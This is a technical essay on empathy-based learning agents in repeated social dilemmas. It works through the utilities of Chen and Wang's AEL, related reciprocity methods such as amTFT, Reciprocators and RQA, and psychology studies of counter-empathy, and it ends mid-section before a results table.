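Chen and Wang base the idea on a story about early humans, who succeeded and failed together when they hunted in groups. They suppose that this shared fortune gradually turned into empathy, and that the same process produced counter-empathy when a group outgrew its resources and one member's gain became another's loss. They model this process on the psychologist Donald Hebb's proposal that the link between two neurons strengthens when they fire together and weakens when they fire apart. In AEL, the payoffs of two agents take the place of the two neurons. Chen and Wang offer this as an analogy and don't claim that synapses explain empathy.

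### From payoffs to an empathy weight

AEL first puts payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, by subtracting the lowest payoff seen so far and dividing by the range. The standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. It then compares its own payoffs with its partner's in the current round and the w rounds before it:

e = 1 − (2/√(w + 1)) × √(d₀² + d₁² + … + d_w²),

where d₀ is the difference between the two payoffs in the current round, d₁ the difference one round earlier, and so on. The second square root is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists of payoffs. Dividing by √(w + 1) keeps the weight between −1 and 1 however long the window is. If the two agents have earned the same in every round of the window, e is 1. If one has earned the maximum and the other the minimum throughout, e is −1.

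The agent's utility for the round is its own payoff plus e times its partner's, with one such term for each other agent when there are more than two. Chen and Wang write this weight as λ, but it corresponds to e and not to the λ in (1 − λ) × own payoff + λ × partner's payoff, because the agent's own payoff always counts in full. The agent has to see its partner's payoffs, and Chen and Wang also assume that the same pair of actions always produces the same payoffs.

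### The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt

In the simplest case, w = 0, only the current round counts and e = 1 − 2d₀. Chen and Wang don't give the resulting utilities, but these and the other utilities calculated below follow from the definitions.

| Outcome for the agent | Own payoff, partner's payoff (scaled) | e | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.6, 0.6 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Agent exploits partner | 1, 0 | −1 | 1.0 |
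| Both defect | 0.2, 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Partner exploits agent | 0, 1 | −1 | −1.0 |

Cooperation is now the best reply to cooperation (1.2 against 1.0) and defection is still the best reply to defection (0.4 against −1.0), so the game is a stag hunt. No fixed weight can turn the game with the standard payoffs into a stag hunt.

The agent still needs a lot of confidence in its partner. If the partner cooperates with probability q, cooperating is worth 1.2q − (1 − q) and defecting is worth 1.0q + 0.4(1 − q). Cooperating is at least as good when

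1.6q ≥ 1.4, which means q ≥ 0.875.

The required confidence is so high because the agent can lose much more by cooperating than it can gain. If its partner cooperates, cooperating earns the agent 0.2 more than defecting, but if its partner defects, cooperating earns it 1.4 less.

Other prisoner's dilemmas behave similarly. On the 0-to-1 scale T is always 1 and S is always 0, so exploiting is always worth 1 and being exploited is always worth −1. Write R̂ and P̂ for the scaled values of R and P. Mutual cooperation is worth 2R̂, which exceeds 1 exactly when 2R > T + S. Most definitions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma include this condition anyway, because otherwise two players could earn more by taking turns to exploit each other. The confidence needed is

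q ≥ (1 + 2P̂)/(2R̂ + 2P̂),

and since R̂ is less than 1, this is above one half in every prisoner's dilemma. Game theorists call defection the risk-dominant choice in such a case, meaning that it is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to do either thing. Peysakhovich and Lerer point to work in evolutionary game theory in which large populations end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium and not at the one that pays best. So AEL's utilities make cooperation possible, but they don't make it likely from an uncertain start.

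With w = 0, the word "adaptive" is also a little generous. The weight depends only on the outcome it is applied to, so the utility is a fixed formula:

own payoff + partner's payoff − 2 × (size of the difference) × partner's payoff.

This is ordinary concern for the partner combined with a dislike of inequality. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2026) explicitly gives its agents the same two motives, on the hypothesis that both together create more opportunities to cooperate than either alone. An AEL agent acquires a memory only when w is at least 1.

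### One unequal round delays forgiveness

Chen and Wang used w = 1 in their experiments, so the weight covers the current round and the previous one. In the prisoner's dilemma, the scaled difference is 1 for an unequal round and 0 for an equal one. The utilities therefore depend on whether the previous round was equal.

| Outcome for the agent | After an equal round | After an unequal round |
|---|---|---|
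| Both cooperate | 1.20 | 0.35 |
| Agent exploits partner | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both defect | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Partner exploits agent | −0.41 | −1.00 |

After an equal round, the game is again a stag hunt, and cooperation is the better choice if the partner cooperates at least 80% of the time, a slightly lower threshold than before. After an unequal round, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and defection has the higher utility whatever the partner does.

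Suppose a partner defects once on a cooperating AEL agent and then immediately returns to cooperating. The agent now values mutual cooperation at 0.35 and exploiting the partner at 1.00. If it exploits the partner, that round is also unequal, so the next round looks just as bad. An agent that always took the higher utility could reach an equal round only if both players defected at the same time, after which the game would become a stag hunt again.

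An agent that planned far enough ahead would cooperate at once. It would give up 0.65 in the first round but gain 0.20 in every later one, so it would be ahead after four more rounds. AEL does not plan ahead, but it can get past the bad round by remembering how good cooperation once was.

### Random play, greedy play and an optimistic score

AEL begins with 250 rounds of random play, during which it records the utility that each action produced. It then enters a greedy phase of at least 250 rounds, in which it always takes the action with the higher score:

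score = average + (β^m × best − average)/√(n + 1).

Here "average" is a running average of the action's utility, in which each new result has a weight of 10%, and "best" is the highest utility the action has produced. The count n is the number of times the agent has chosen the action since it last cleared its counts. The factor β is 0.99, and m goes up by one when the agent fails to repeat its best overall utility right after getting it.

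When n is 0, the score is the action's best result so far, slightly discounted. As the agent keeps choosing the action, the score moves towards the average. For example, if cooperation's best utility is 1.2 and its average has fallen to 0, its score is 1.2 at first, 0.6 after three more tries and 0.4 after eight (holding the average at 0 and ignoring the discount). From time to time the agent clears its counts and judges every action by its best result again. The pseudocode seems to make it do this almost every round at the start of training and less often later, so early on the agent would keep cooperating almost regardless of the reply.

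This score leads AEL to cooperate where a learner that compared average utilities would defect. While both agents play at random, each cooperates half the time, so with w = 0 the average utility is (1.2 − 1.0)/2 = 0.1 for cooperating and (1.0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7 for defecting. AEL instead compares the best results, which are 1.2 for cooperating and 1.0 for defecting. If its partner is another AEL agent that enters its greedy phase at the same time, both cooperate and both get 1.2.

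Optimism would not be enough without the empathy weight, because an agent that looked only at its own best payoff would remember the 5 it got by exploiting its partner. Chen and Wang compare AEL with Q-learners, which lack both the empathy weight and the optimistic score, so the comparison can't show how much each contributes. The Q-learners of Bertrand and colleagues, which had no empathy but started with optimistic estimates, suggest that optimism could contribute a lot. Running AEL with the weight held at 0 and running Q-learners on AEL's utilities would have been useful tests.

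*Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes several earlier optimistic learners, which discount bad results in case the partner was only exploring. Those that rely on the highest payoff seen are vulnerable when payoffs are noisy, because one lucky result can make a poor action look good. Hysteretic Q-learning reduces this problem by learning more slowly from results that are worse than expected than from better ones, but misleading noise can still draw it towards poor behaviour. Lenient learners ignore bad results at first and rely more on averages as they gain experience. AEL's score resembles leniency, except that clearing the counts restarts the leniency. Chen and Wang avoid the problem of noise by assuming fixed payoffs.

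After the 250 greedy rounds, AEL is supposed to stay greedy if its last three payoffs are steady and return to random play if they are changing. But the printed formula for this check gives a positive number whenever any of the three payoffs is above zero, even if they are steady. For three payoffs of 0.6, it gives 3.33 instead of zero. An agent that followed the formula literally would therefore keep returning to random play. The experiments presumably used something like the slope of an ordinary trend line, which is zero for steady payoffs.

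Chen and Wang set the length of the greedy phase from experience and acknowledge a trade-off. A long phase makes two agents more likely to be greedy at the same time, and it gives a partner without empathy time to detect the agent's goodwill. But an agent that stays greedy too long explores too little to detect that its partner has changed.

They also claim that AEL converges, meaning that the average gap between its utility and the best available utility shrinks to zero. They say this is easy to prove if β = 1 and each agent has a unique best action that is consistent with the other's. Their sketch of the proof is that the greedy phases eventually overlap, both agents try their best action, and neither has a reason to leave it. The experiments used β = 0.99, which the claim doesn't cover. Even where the claim holds, it is about the agents' utilities, which match good payoffs only in games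 where equal and high payoffs go together.

### What AEL agents do with each other

In the prisoner's dilemma, two AEL agents settled on mutual cooperation after a few rounds, while two Q-learners mostly defected. Chen and Wang also report that a Q-learner came to cooperate with AEL, a result that depends on how the Q-learner responds to its partner's behaviour. The paper plots the results as curves averaged over 10 runs, without final figures or a measure of how much the runs differed. When a curve is close to full cooperation, few runs can have failed, but 10 runs are too few to show how often a pair gets stuck in mutual defection, which remains an equilibrium of the agents' own utilities.

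The second game, the ultimatum game, has no gain from cooperation. A proposer offers to split 10 units between itself and a responder. If the responder accepts, each gets the proposed share, and if it refuses, both get nothing. A purely selfish responder would accept any positive amount, so a selfish proposer should offer as little as possible. Two Q-learners ended up close to this in most cases, while two AEL agents settled on an even split.

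The utilities explain why. Once the same division has been repeated for at least two rounds, refusing is worth 0 to both.

| Proposer keeps | Proposer's utility if accepted | Responder's utility if accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 7 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 0.84 | −0.44 |
| 10 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

The proposer values keeping everything and splitting evenly equally, so it has no unique best action and the convergence claim does not apply. The responder breaks the tie because its weight turns negative when the proposer takes 8 or more, and at 9 or 10 it would rather get nothing than accept. Chen and Wang call counter-empathy the key to this result, and the calculation supports them, because with a weight held at 1 the responder would value every accepted division at 1.00 and never refuse. But the responder's utility from an 8–2 split is still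 just above zero, so its refusals rule out only the most extreme offers. The proposer's own preference for equality has to rule out the other unequal offers.

Chen and Wang's third game, the survival game, has two strong agents and two weak ones. Each agent either hunts alone or names a partner, and a team forms only if both name each other. A weak agent gets 1 alone and 2 with the other weak agent. A strong agent gets 3 alone and 6 with the other strong agent. A mixed team gets 4. Four Q-learners formed teams of equal strength, while four AEL agents formed mixed teams.

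Chen and Wang present the mixed teams as serving the overall interest. But if each hunter receives the listed amount, two mixed teams earn 16 in total, the same as two teams of equals (6 + 6 + 2 + 2). With AEL, each strong agent gave up 2 units and each weak agent gained 2. This redistribution may well be desirable, but it does not solve a social dilemma.

The result also depends on how AEL scales the payoffs. If all four agents share one scale from 1 to 6, everyone in a mixed team has a scaled payoff of 0.6, every weight is 1, and a strong agent's utility is 2.4, compared with 1.76 when the strong agents hunt together. If each agent's payoffs are scaled by that agent's own highest and lowest, as in the printed formula, a strong agent's utility is 0 in a mixed team and 1.78 with the other strong agent, so it should prefer the other strong agent. The reported teams therefore make sense only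 on a common scale. The choice of scale doesn't matter in the prisoner's dilemma or the ultimatum game, where both players face the same range of payoffs, but anyone applying AEL to unequal agents would first have to choose one.

A follow-up design, the Empathy-based Interactive Learner from *artificial empathy*, lets the designer make part of this choice. Adjustable "temperatures" switch the agent between modes called collectivity, equality, oligopoly and monopoly. In tests on the same three games and a multi-player ultimatum game, the equality mode improved cooperation and made outcomes fairer.

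### Partners that change their behaviour

Chen and Wang tested AEL against two scripted partners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. One cooperated at first and later switched to permanent defection. The other did the reverse. AEL adjusted to both, but it took longer to stop cooperating with the first than to start cooperating with the second.

That is the opposite of what we would expect from the utilities alone. With w = 1, a single unequal round makes defection the better reply, so withdrawal should be quick and forgiveness slow. The optimistic score probably accounts for the difference. An agent that has experienced mutual cooperation keeps 1.2 as cooperation's best result, and it tries cooperation again each time it clears its counts. The discount barely lowers this value, because m increases only when the agent falls from its best utility. When the partner switches to permanent defection,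 this happens once, and the remembered 1.2 drops to 1.19. The agent would have to regain and lose mutual cooperation 18 more times before the remembered value fell below the 1.0 it gets from exploiting.

When the partner improves, the agent has no such memory to overcome. It has been defecting against a defector, and the partner's switch to cooperation raises its payoff from 1 to 5. If the stability check works as intended, this jump sends the agent back to random play, where it learns that mutual cooperation is worth 1.2 to it. It then starts cooperating, which lowers its payoff from 5 to 3. A self-interested agent facing an unconditional cooperator would have no reason to do this, so it is the clearest sign in the experiments that the empathy weight changes what the agent optimizes.

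Chen and Wang consider the slow withdrawal a virtue because AEL shows goodwill before it protects itself. Against a permanent defector, AEL eventually raises its payoff from 0 to 1, which an agent with a high fixed weight never does. But each extra round of cooperation lowers AEL's payoff by 1 and raises the defector's by 4. Chen and Wang report that AEL withdraws more slowly than it returns to cooperation, but they don't give the number of rounds, so its total loss is unknown. They also tested only partners that switch once. Because of this difference in speed, a partner that alternated between winning AEL back and exploiting it would be a harder test.

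### Similar payoffs are not the same as goodwill

AEL's weight measures only how close two payoffs are. Two agents that defect on each other in every round earn the same low payoff, so the formula gives each a weight of 1 towards the other, as much empathy as between two agents that always cooperate. Having similar payoffs is also different from the shared fortune in the hunting story. If one agent earns 1.0 and then 0.8 while its partner earns 0.4 and then 0.2, their payoffs move together perfectly, but they differ by 0.6 in both rounds, so the weight is −0.2.

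The formula also doesn't account for which agent earned more, so when one agent exploits another, both agents' weights fall by the same amount. With w = 1, both weights are −0.41 in the next round, even if that round is equal. The inequality therefore lowers the exploiter's weight even though its partner only cooperated.

Psychologists define counter-empathy more broadly than a negative weight. *Establishing a counter-empathy processing model* (Jie, Fan and colleagues, 2021) defines it as any emotional reaction that is out of line with the other person's feelings. Empathy fades in the weak form and reverses in the strong form. Only the strong form corresponds to e < 0, and it includes *Schadenfreude* (pleasure at another's misfortune) and *Glückschmerz* (pain at another's good fortune).

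Some evidence suggests that these feelings depend on whether interests coincide. Cikara, Bruneau and colleagues (2014), in *Their pain gives us pleasure*, assigned people recruited online to one of two invented teams. They told some that the teams were competing for a bonus, some that the teams would earn it together, and some that each team could earn it independently. The 202 people included in the analysis then read about small events that happened to members of both teams, such as eating a good sandwich or getting soaked by a taxi, and rated how good and how bad each event made them feel.

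When the teams competed, people felt less empathy for members of the other team than for their own, and they reported more pleasure at the other team's misfortunes (Schadenfreude) and more displeasure at its good fortune (Glückschmerz). These differences were smaller when the teams were independent. When the teams worked together, the only remaining difference was that people took somewhat more pleasure in good events for their own team. None of these events affected the bonus, so the relationship between the teams influenced how people felt even about unrelated events.

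This fits Chen and Wang's hunting story better than it fits their formula. In further experiments, Cikara and colleagues told participants that the other team had fallen behind or was no longer a threat, and the bias remained. In AEL with w = 1, an unequal round has no effect on empathy once two equal rounds have followed it. That memory is too short if empathy is supposed to be a lasting disposition formed by shared fortune. Cikara and colleagues also exclude from their definition of empathy cases where the observer's own outcome is tied to the other person's. Someone who will share the meat, for example, has a selfish reason to be pleased about a successful hunt.

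Experiments with money have this problem. Jie, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Interest Induces Counter-Empathy at the Late Stage of Empathic Responses*, had 26 students watch someone divide 10 yuan and rate how unpleasant the result was, from 0 to 4. When the students were only observing, their ratings were 3.2 when another player got the smaller share and 0.7 when that player got the larger one. When the money was split between the other player and themselves, the ratings reversed, to 0.8 when the other player got less and 3.0 when they got more. But the total was fixed, so a larger share for the other player meant a smaller one for the student. The students may have minded their own loss without resenting the other player's gain.

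### Human empathy and the partner's fairness

Singer, Seymour and colleagues (2006), in *Empathic neural responses are modulated by the perceived fairness of others*, avoided this by measuring empathy after the game. Sixteen men and sixteen women played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the players moved in turn. The volunteer could send points to another player, who could then send some back, and points sent in either direction were tripled. The other players were two actors, one who returned large amounts and one who returned small amounts. The volunteers then lay in a brain scanner and watched both actors' hands, knowing when each was receiving a painful electric shock.

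When the fair player was in pain, both men and women showed activity in brain regions that also respond to one's own pain. When the unfair player was in pain, men showed no such increase in one of these regions, the fronto-insular cortex. They showed more activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region associated with reward, and this activity was stronger in men who expressed a greater desire for revenge. Women's empathic response was slightly weaker for the unfair player than for the fair one, but not significantly so.

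The missing pain response looks like the empathy weight e falling towards zero, and the reward response looks like e becoming negative. Singer and colleagues connect their findings to economic theories in which people value the gains of others positively if those others behave fairly and negatively if they don't. A weight that depends on conduct in this way would often differ from AEL's. AEL's weight is 1 after mutual defection, although neither player has behaved well, and it is negative after an agent has exploited a cooperator, although the partner has given the agent no reason for hostility.

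The experiment doesn't show whether people base their empathy on conduct or on payoffs, because the unfair player both behaved badly and left the volunteer with less money. Either rule predicts less empathy for that player. To tell the rules apart, an experimenter would need a partner who earned more than the volunteer by luck, or one who behaved badly without profiting from it.

The difference between men and women is also uncertain. Singer and colleagues wrote that it needed confirmation and that a physical punishment might have made the effect easier to find in men. *Empathic concern for violators modulates victims' evaluation of third-party punishment outcomes* cites a later, large EEG study that found no reliable gender difference in empathic brain responses. Fairness also does not seem to affect every response to another person. In *Is Brain Activity during Action Observation Modulated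 by the Perceived Fairness of the Actor?*, Etzel, Valchev and colleagues (2016) used a similar game with fair and unfair players, then showed 16 men films of those players handling everyday objects. The players' fairness had at most a subtle effect on brain activity.

Some later learning agents are closer to the human pattern. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe an agent that learns its social relationship with each partner from experience and bases its generosity on that relationship. The aim is for the agent to help others without being exploited.

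## How a self-interested learner comes to cooperate with a responsive partner

Chen and Wang also paired AEL with a "rational" agent, which they list as a Q-learner, a kind of self-interested learner. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Q-learners mostly defected on each other, but one paired with AEL eventually came to cooperate. This took much longer than the few rounds two AEL agents needed. Because the rational agent was a learner, the result doesn't show what a strategist would do.

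Chen and Wang argue that AEL changed the average payoffs of the Q-learner's actions. AEL cooperated at first and withdrew when the Q-learner kept defecting, so the payoff for defection fell from 5 to 1. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the Q-learner benefits only if it attributes the lower payoff to its earlier defections, and a simple learner can easily attribute it to cooperation instead.

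In ultimatum games between AEL and a Q-learner, AEL ended up offering half when it was the proposer. The Q-learner gains by accepting any positive offer, so the even split must come mainly from AEL's own preference for equal payoffs. With the roles reversed, the Q-learner had to adapt, and AEL got a better share than a Q-learner did from another Q-learner. But AEL still slightly prefers an 8–2 split to nothing, so a selfish proposer has to offer about 2 units and has no reason to offer 5.

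Chen and Wang list AEL's settings but not the Q-learner's learning rate, exploration rate or memory. Without these, we can't rebuild their Q-learner and can only work out which kinds of Q-learner a responsive partner could teach to cooperate. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, by comparison, gives enough detail to rebuild its Q-learner, which remembers what both players did in the last round, has a learning rate of 0.10 and explores in 10% of rounds.

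### How long the learner has to stick with an action

Suppose the partner copies the learner's behaviour after a delay of L rounds, and the learner alternates between N rounds of cooperation and N rounds of defection, with N at least as large as L. When the learner switches to cooperation, the partner keeps defecting for L rounds, so the learner gets S in those rounds and R in the remaining N − L. When it switches to defection, it gets T for L rounds and P for the rest. Cooperation earns more on average when

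L × S + (N − L) × R > L × T + (N − L) × P,

which rearranges to

N > L × (1 + (T − S)/(R − P)).

With the standard payoffs, (T − S)/(R − P) is 5/2, so N must exceed 3.5L. Tit-for-tat has a delay of one round, and the averages against it are as follows.

| Rounds per run (N) | Average payoff while cooperating | Average payoff while defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.33 |
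| 4 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

A learner that changes its action every round would conclude that defection earns 5 and cooperation earns nothing, even though its partner rewards cooperation as reliably as any partner could.

This is a simplified calculation. It assumes an exact copy, a fixed delay and runs of equal length, and AEL fits none of these assumptions well. In particular, AEL takes longer to withdraw cooperation than to restore it. If the partner takes W rounds to withdraw and F rounds to forgive, the condition with the standard payoffs becomes

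N > 2W + 1.5F.

Each extra round in which the partner keeps cooperating with a defecting Q-learner therefore makes it harder for the Q-learner to learn to cooperate, and does so more than an extra round in which the partner keeps defecting after the Q-learner has resumed cooperating. AEL's slow withdrawal gives the Q-learner more chances to experience mutual cooperation, but it also lets the Q-learner earn 5 from defecting for longer.

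### Why a single defection misleads a learner without memory

In ordinary exploration, a learner that usually cooperates defects for a single round rather than many in a row, then goes back to cooperating. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the round of the defection and retaliates in the next one, when the learner is cooperating again. The learner therefore attributes the payoff of 5 to defection and the punishment, a payoff of 0, to cooperation.

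A Q-learner with no memory keeps one entry per action. Suppose its learning rate is 0.1, it ignores future rewards, and its entries are 3.0 for cooperation and 2.9 for defection. One exploratory defection earns 5 and raises the defection entry to 3.11, so the learner defects again. Tit-for-tat now defects too, the learner earns 1, and the defection entry drops to 2.90. Cooperation now has the higher entry, so the learner cooperates, but tit-for-tat copies its last defection. The learner earns 0, the cooperation entry falls to 2.7, and the learner goes back to defecting after a single round of cooperation.

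The same thing happens at any learning rate. The learner returns to cooperation only when the entry for defection has just fallen below the entry for cooperation. Its first payoff on returning is S, which is lower than the P it was getting from defection, so the cooperation entry immediately drops below the defection entry. Unless it happens to explore, the learner never cooperates for a second round in a row, when tit-for-tat would have rewarded it.

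A memory of the last round solves this problem. Tit-for-tat's next move is always the learner's own last move, so a learner that can see that move knows which payoffs are available now. It also learns that defecting leads to a situation in which its partner defects. At γ = 0.9, defecting once and then returning to cooperation is worth 5 + 0 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.3, slightly less than the 30 from permanent cooperation. Cooperation comes out ahead of a single defection when

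R + γR > T + γS, which means γ > (T − R)/(R − S).

The right-hand side is the cooperator threshold for the empathy weight e, which is 2/3 with the standard payoffs. The two match because defecting on a cooperator lowers the partner's payoff by R − S, and tit-for-tat lowers the learner's payoff by the same amount one round later. In this comparison, the weight a selfish learner gives to the next round plays the same role as e in an empathic agent.

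In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) tested Q-learners with different amounts and types of memory. All of them learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, which means cooperating if they give enough weight to the future. Cooperation would have been much harder to learn against grim trigger, which never cooperates again after its partner defects.

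Q-learners had more trouble cooperating with each other. Each one's behaviour kept changing as it learned, and neither had a built-in policy for encouraging cooperation. Those with longer histories, lookup tables instead of neural networks, and longer periods of exploration did best.

Memory alone is not enough to make two learners cooperate. In an appendix to *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018), pairs of policy-gradient learners remembered the last round and began every game as if both had just cooperated. They could have learned tit-for-tat, grim trigger or Pavlov, but they cooperated reliably only when the payoffs were changed so that cooperating was the better choice whatever the partner did. Tit-for-tat can teach a learner to cooperate because it responds the same way from the first round, whereas a second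 learner first has to learn to respond to its partner.

A memory of one round also helps only if the partner reacts within a round. If the partner takes ten rounds to react, the learner can infer little from the last round about which of its actions caused the reaction, and long runs matter again.

### Comparing actions by how the partner would have reacted

Learning theorists have studied a more general form of this problem. They often judge a learner by its regret, the difference between what it earned and what the best single action would have earned. The usual definition holds the partner's moves fixed. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, pointed out that this makes little sense when the partner reacts, because a different action would have led to different moves. They proposed policy regret, which compares what the learner earned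 with what it would have earned if it had played another action throughout and the partner had reacted to that.

After the first round against tit-for-tat, a learner that always defects has no ordinary regret, because cooperating with a defecting partner would have earned 0 instead of 1. But its policy regret is about 2 a round, because permanent cooperation would have earned 3. A learner that always cooperates has an ordinary regret of 2 a round, because defecting against a cooperating partner would have earned 5 instead of 3, but it has no policy regret in a long game. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether a learner that avoids policy regret also avoids ordinary regret, and the learner that always cooperates with tit-for-tat is a clear counterexample.

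The remedy that Arora and colleagues propose is to act in blocks. The learner chooses an action, repeats it for a whole block, and updates once on the block's average payoff. If the partner remembers only the last L rounds and each block lasts N rounds, with N greater than L, then over n rounds the policy regret is at most

N × Reg(n/N) + nL/N + N,

where Reg(n/N) is the ordinary regret of the underlying algorithm over n/N decisions and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The middle term covers the rounds at the start of each block in which the partner is still reacting to the previous block. Those are the same L rounds that make cooperation look bad in the run-length calculation.

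A block only slightly longer than the partner's memory satisfies the theorem but isn't much use. With L = 1 and N = 2, the middle term allows a loss in half of all rounds, and the table above shows that defection still looks better. Arora and colleagues therefore lengthen the blocks as the game gets longer. When the learner chooses from a fixed set of actions, blocks that grow with the cube root of n keep the total policy regret to the order of n^(2/3), so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

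They also proved that no learner can guarantee this against every partner with unlimited memory. Their counterexample is an extreme form of grim trigger, an opponent that punishes the learner forever if the learner's first move is wrong.

Chen and Wang's Q-learner presumably didn't act in blocks. It may have had some memory, or it may have benefited because AEL doesn't strictly copy its partner. AEL occasionally tries cooperation again after a defection, so a Q-learner returning to cooperation might sometimes earn 3 immediately, where it would have earned 0 against tit-for-tat. We can't tell from the published settings which explanation is right.

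### Tit-for-tat when cooperation is not a single move

Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move, so it can't be applied directly to games in which cooperating takes many steps. Lerer and Peysakhovich adapted it to these games in approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), which first trains two policies by self-play. The cooperative policy learns from the sum of both players' rewards, which amounts to an empathy weight of 1, and the selfish policy learns from the agent's own reward alone.

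The agent begins with the cooperative policy. Whenever its partner deviates from this policy, the agent simulates how the game would continue with and without the deviation to estimate how much the partner gained. When the total of these gains passes a threshold, the agent switches to its selfish policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, and then returns to cooperation.

The main test was Coins, a game played on a five-by-five grid where coins appear in two colours, one for each player. A player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Two selfishly trained agents earned about 2 points each per game, two pure cooperators earned 68, and two amTFT agents earned 63. Against a selfish agent, the pure cooperator lost 56 points and amTFT lost 14. The selfish agent earned 109 points against the pure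 cooperator but only 32 against amTFT, less than the 65 a cooperator earned with amTFT.

Judging the partner by the effects of its moves was important because two agents can cooperate in Coins while taking different routes across the grid. A version of grim trigger that treated every unexpected move as a defection earned 2 points when paired with itself, no better than the selfish agents.

The trained partners in these tournaments no longer learn. In a separate experiment, Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a new selfish learner against a teacher whose strategy was fixed. The learner came to exploit a purely cooperative teacher and to take every coin when the teacher was selfish. With amTFT as the teacher, it learned to cooperate, and both players earned more than they did when the teacher was selfish. Lerer and Peysakhovich could not repeat this in a modified version of the video game Pong.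 The punishment would matter only to a learner that gave a lot of weight to the future, and their training algorithm was unstable for such a learner.

amTFT has to learn how to cooperate before it meets its partner. The reciprocating agents in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* learn during the game itself, by matching how much a selfish learner's actions help or harm them. One version uses a hand-written score, and the other learns to estimate how each action affects the reciprocator's own future reward. Both improved cooperation in Coins compared with two selfish learners, but neither got close to amTFT's almost perfect cooperation.

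The same experiments suggest that reciprocators have to respond quickly. They respond within an episode, so the selfish learner experiences the consequences of its actions in the same episode. When they only imitated the learner's general policy over many episodes, cooperation did not emerge, because their behaviour within an episode no longer depended on what the learner had just done.

### A reward for returning help and harm

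Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, put retaliation into the agent's reward. Their agent, called a Reciprocator, estimates how much each of its partner's actions raises or lowers its own expected return, compared with what the partner usually does. It keeps a running balance of the help and harm it has received, minus the help and harm it has given back. Its reward for each action is

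own payoff + c × balance × effect on the partner's expected return,

where c is a constant that the designer chooses. If the partner has been helpful, the balance is positive and the Reciprocator gains by helping. If the partner has been harmful, the balance is negative and it gains by harming.

The balance acts like an empathy weight that depends on how the partner behaves. When one agent exploits the other, AEL's weight falls for both agents, while the balance shifts against only the exploiter. This difference brings it closer to the pattern Singer and colleagues found in men.

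Zhou and colleagues tested the idea in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation earns −1 per round and mutual defection −2. Two ordinary self-interested learners earned −1.98 each, so they defected almost all the time. When an ordinary learner was paired with a Reciprocator, it earned −1.06 and the Reciprocator earned −1.03. In this version of the game, the learner calculated exactly how a change in its policy would affect its long-run payoff. It did not need to explore, so it could not make the mistakes that isolated defections cause.

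When the learners had to rely on sampled games, the Reciprocator still brought an ordinary learner to cooperate, but cooperation rose and fell in cycles. Zhou and colleagues suggest that once the learner cooperates predictably, its cooperation no longer counts as unusual help, so the balance shrinks. The Reciprocator then acts mainly on its own payoff and begins to exploit the learner. The learner defects in response, the balance grows large again, and the pair returns to cooperation.

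In their version of Coins, an ordinary PPO learner paired with a Reciprocator learned to collect more of its own coins, and both players finished with positive rewards. Both kept collecting coins at close to the fastest possible rate, so the learner had changed which coins it took rather than just slowing down.

### Reciprocal Q-Augmentation

The most direct test of concern with and without retaliation comes from Morri and colleagues, in a preprint from October 2026. Their method, Reciprocal Q-Augmentation (RQA), estimates the partner's payoff without ever seeing it. The agent learns a value function Q(own move, partner's move) from its own rewards. To see the game from the partner's side, it puts the moves into the same function in the opposite order. Its cooperative policy maximises

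Q(own move, partner's move) + a × Q(partner's predicted move, own move),

where a model of the partner supplies the prediction and the weight a corresponds to e.

Their prisoner's dilemma has payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose the agent predicts that its partner will defect. If the agent cooperates, the first term, counting only the current round, is Q(cooperate, defect) = 0. The second is a × Q(defect, cooperate) = 4a, because the agent knows that it would earn 4 if the roles were reversed. Cooperating is therefore worth 4a and defecting is worth 1 + a, so cooperation is better when a is above 1/3. For these payoffs, the cooperator and defector thresholds are both 1/3, so an agent with a higher a cooperates with everyone.

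As expected, a selfish PPO learner exploited RQA when RQA had only its cooperative policy, earning 3.7 per round to RQA's 0.7. PPO also earned more in the traveler's dilemma, 8.5 to 4.9. In that game, each player names a number from 2 to 10, and the one who names the lower number gets a bonus at the other's expense.

The full version of RQA also learns a punishing policy, called counter-empathy here, which subtracts the partner's estimated value instead of adding it. After each round, the agent takes the value it would have expected if its partner had followed the agent's own cooperative policy, subtracts the value given what the partner actually did, and adds the difference to a running total. If the total passes a threshold, the agent punishes for a fixed number of rounds, resets the total and goes back to cooperating.

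The empathic term does not affect this decision. It depends on the partner's predicted move, not the actual one, so it is the same in both values and cancels out when the agent subtracts them. Only the agent's own loss triggers punishment. Counting only the current round, that loss is 3 each time the partner defects while the agent cooperates.

The length of the punishment matters too. Suppose n defections go unpunished before the agent responds with K rounds of defection. A partner that always defects earns 4 for n rounds and 1 for K rounds. Its average is below the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation when K is greater than n/2. With the standard payoffs, K would have to be greater than n. (A partner that knew the threshold could try to stay just below it, but a learner has to find such a loophole by trial and error.)

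Morri and colleagues tested two versions of the switching agent. In the "frozen" version, they trained its two policies in advance and kept them fixed while PPO learned. In the "learning" version, the agent learned both policies while playing against PPO. The table shows the combined payoffs at the end of training.

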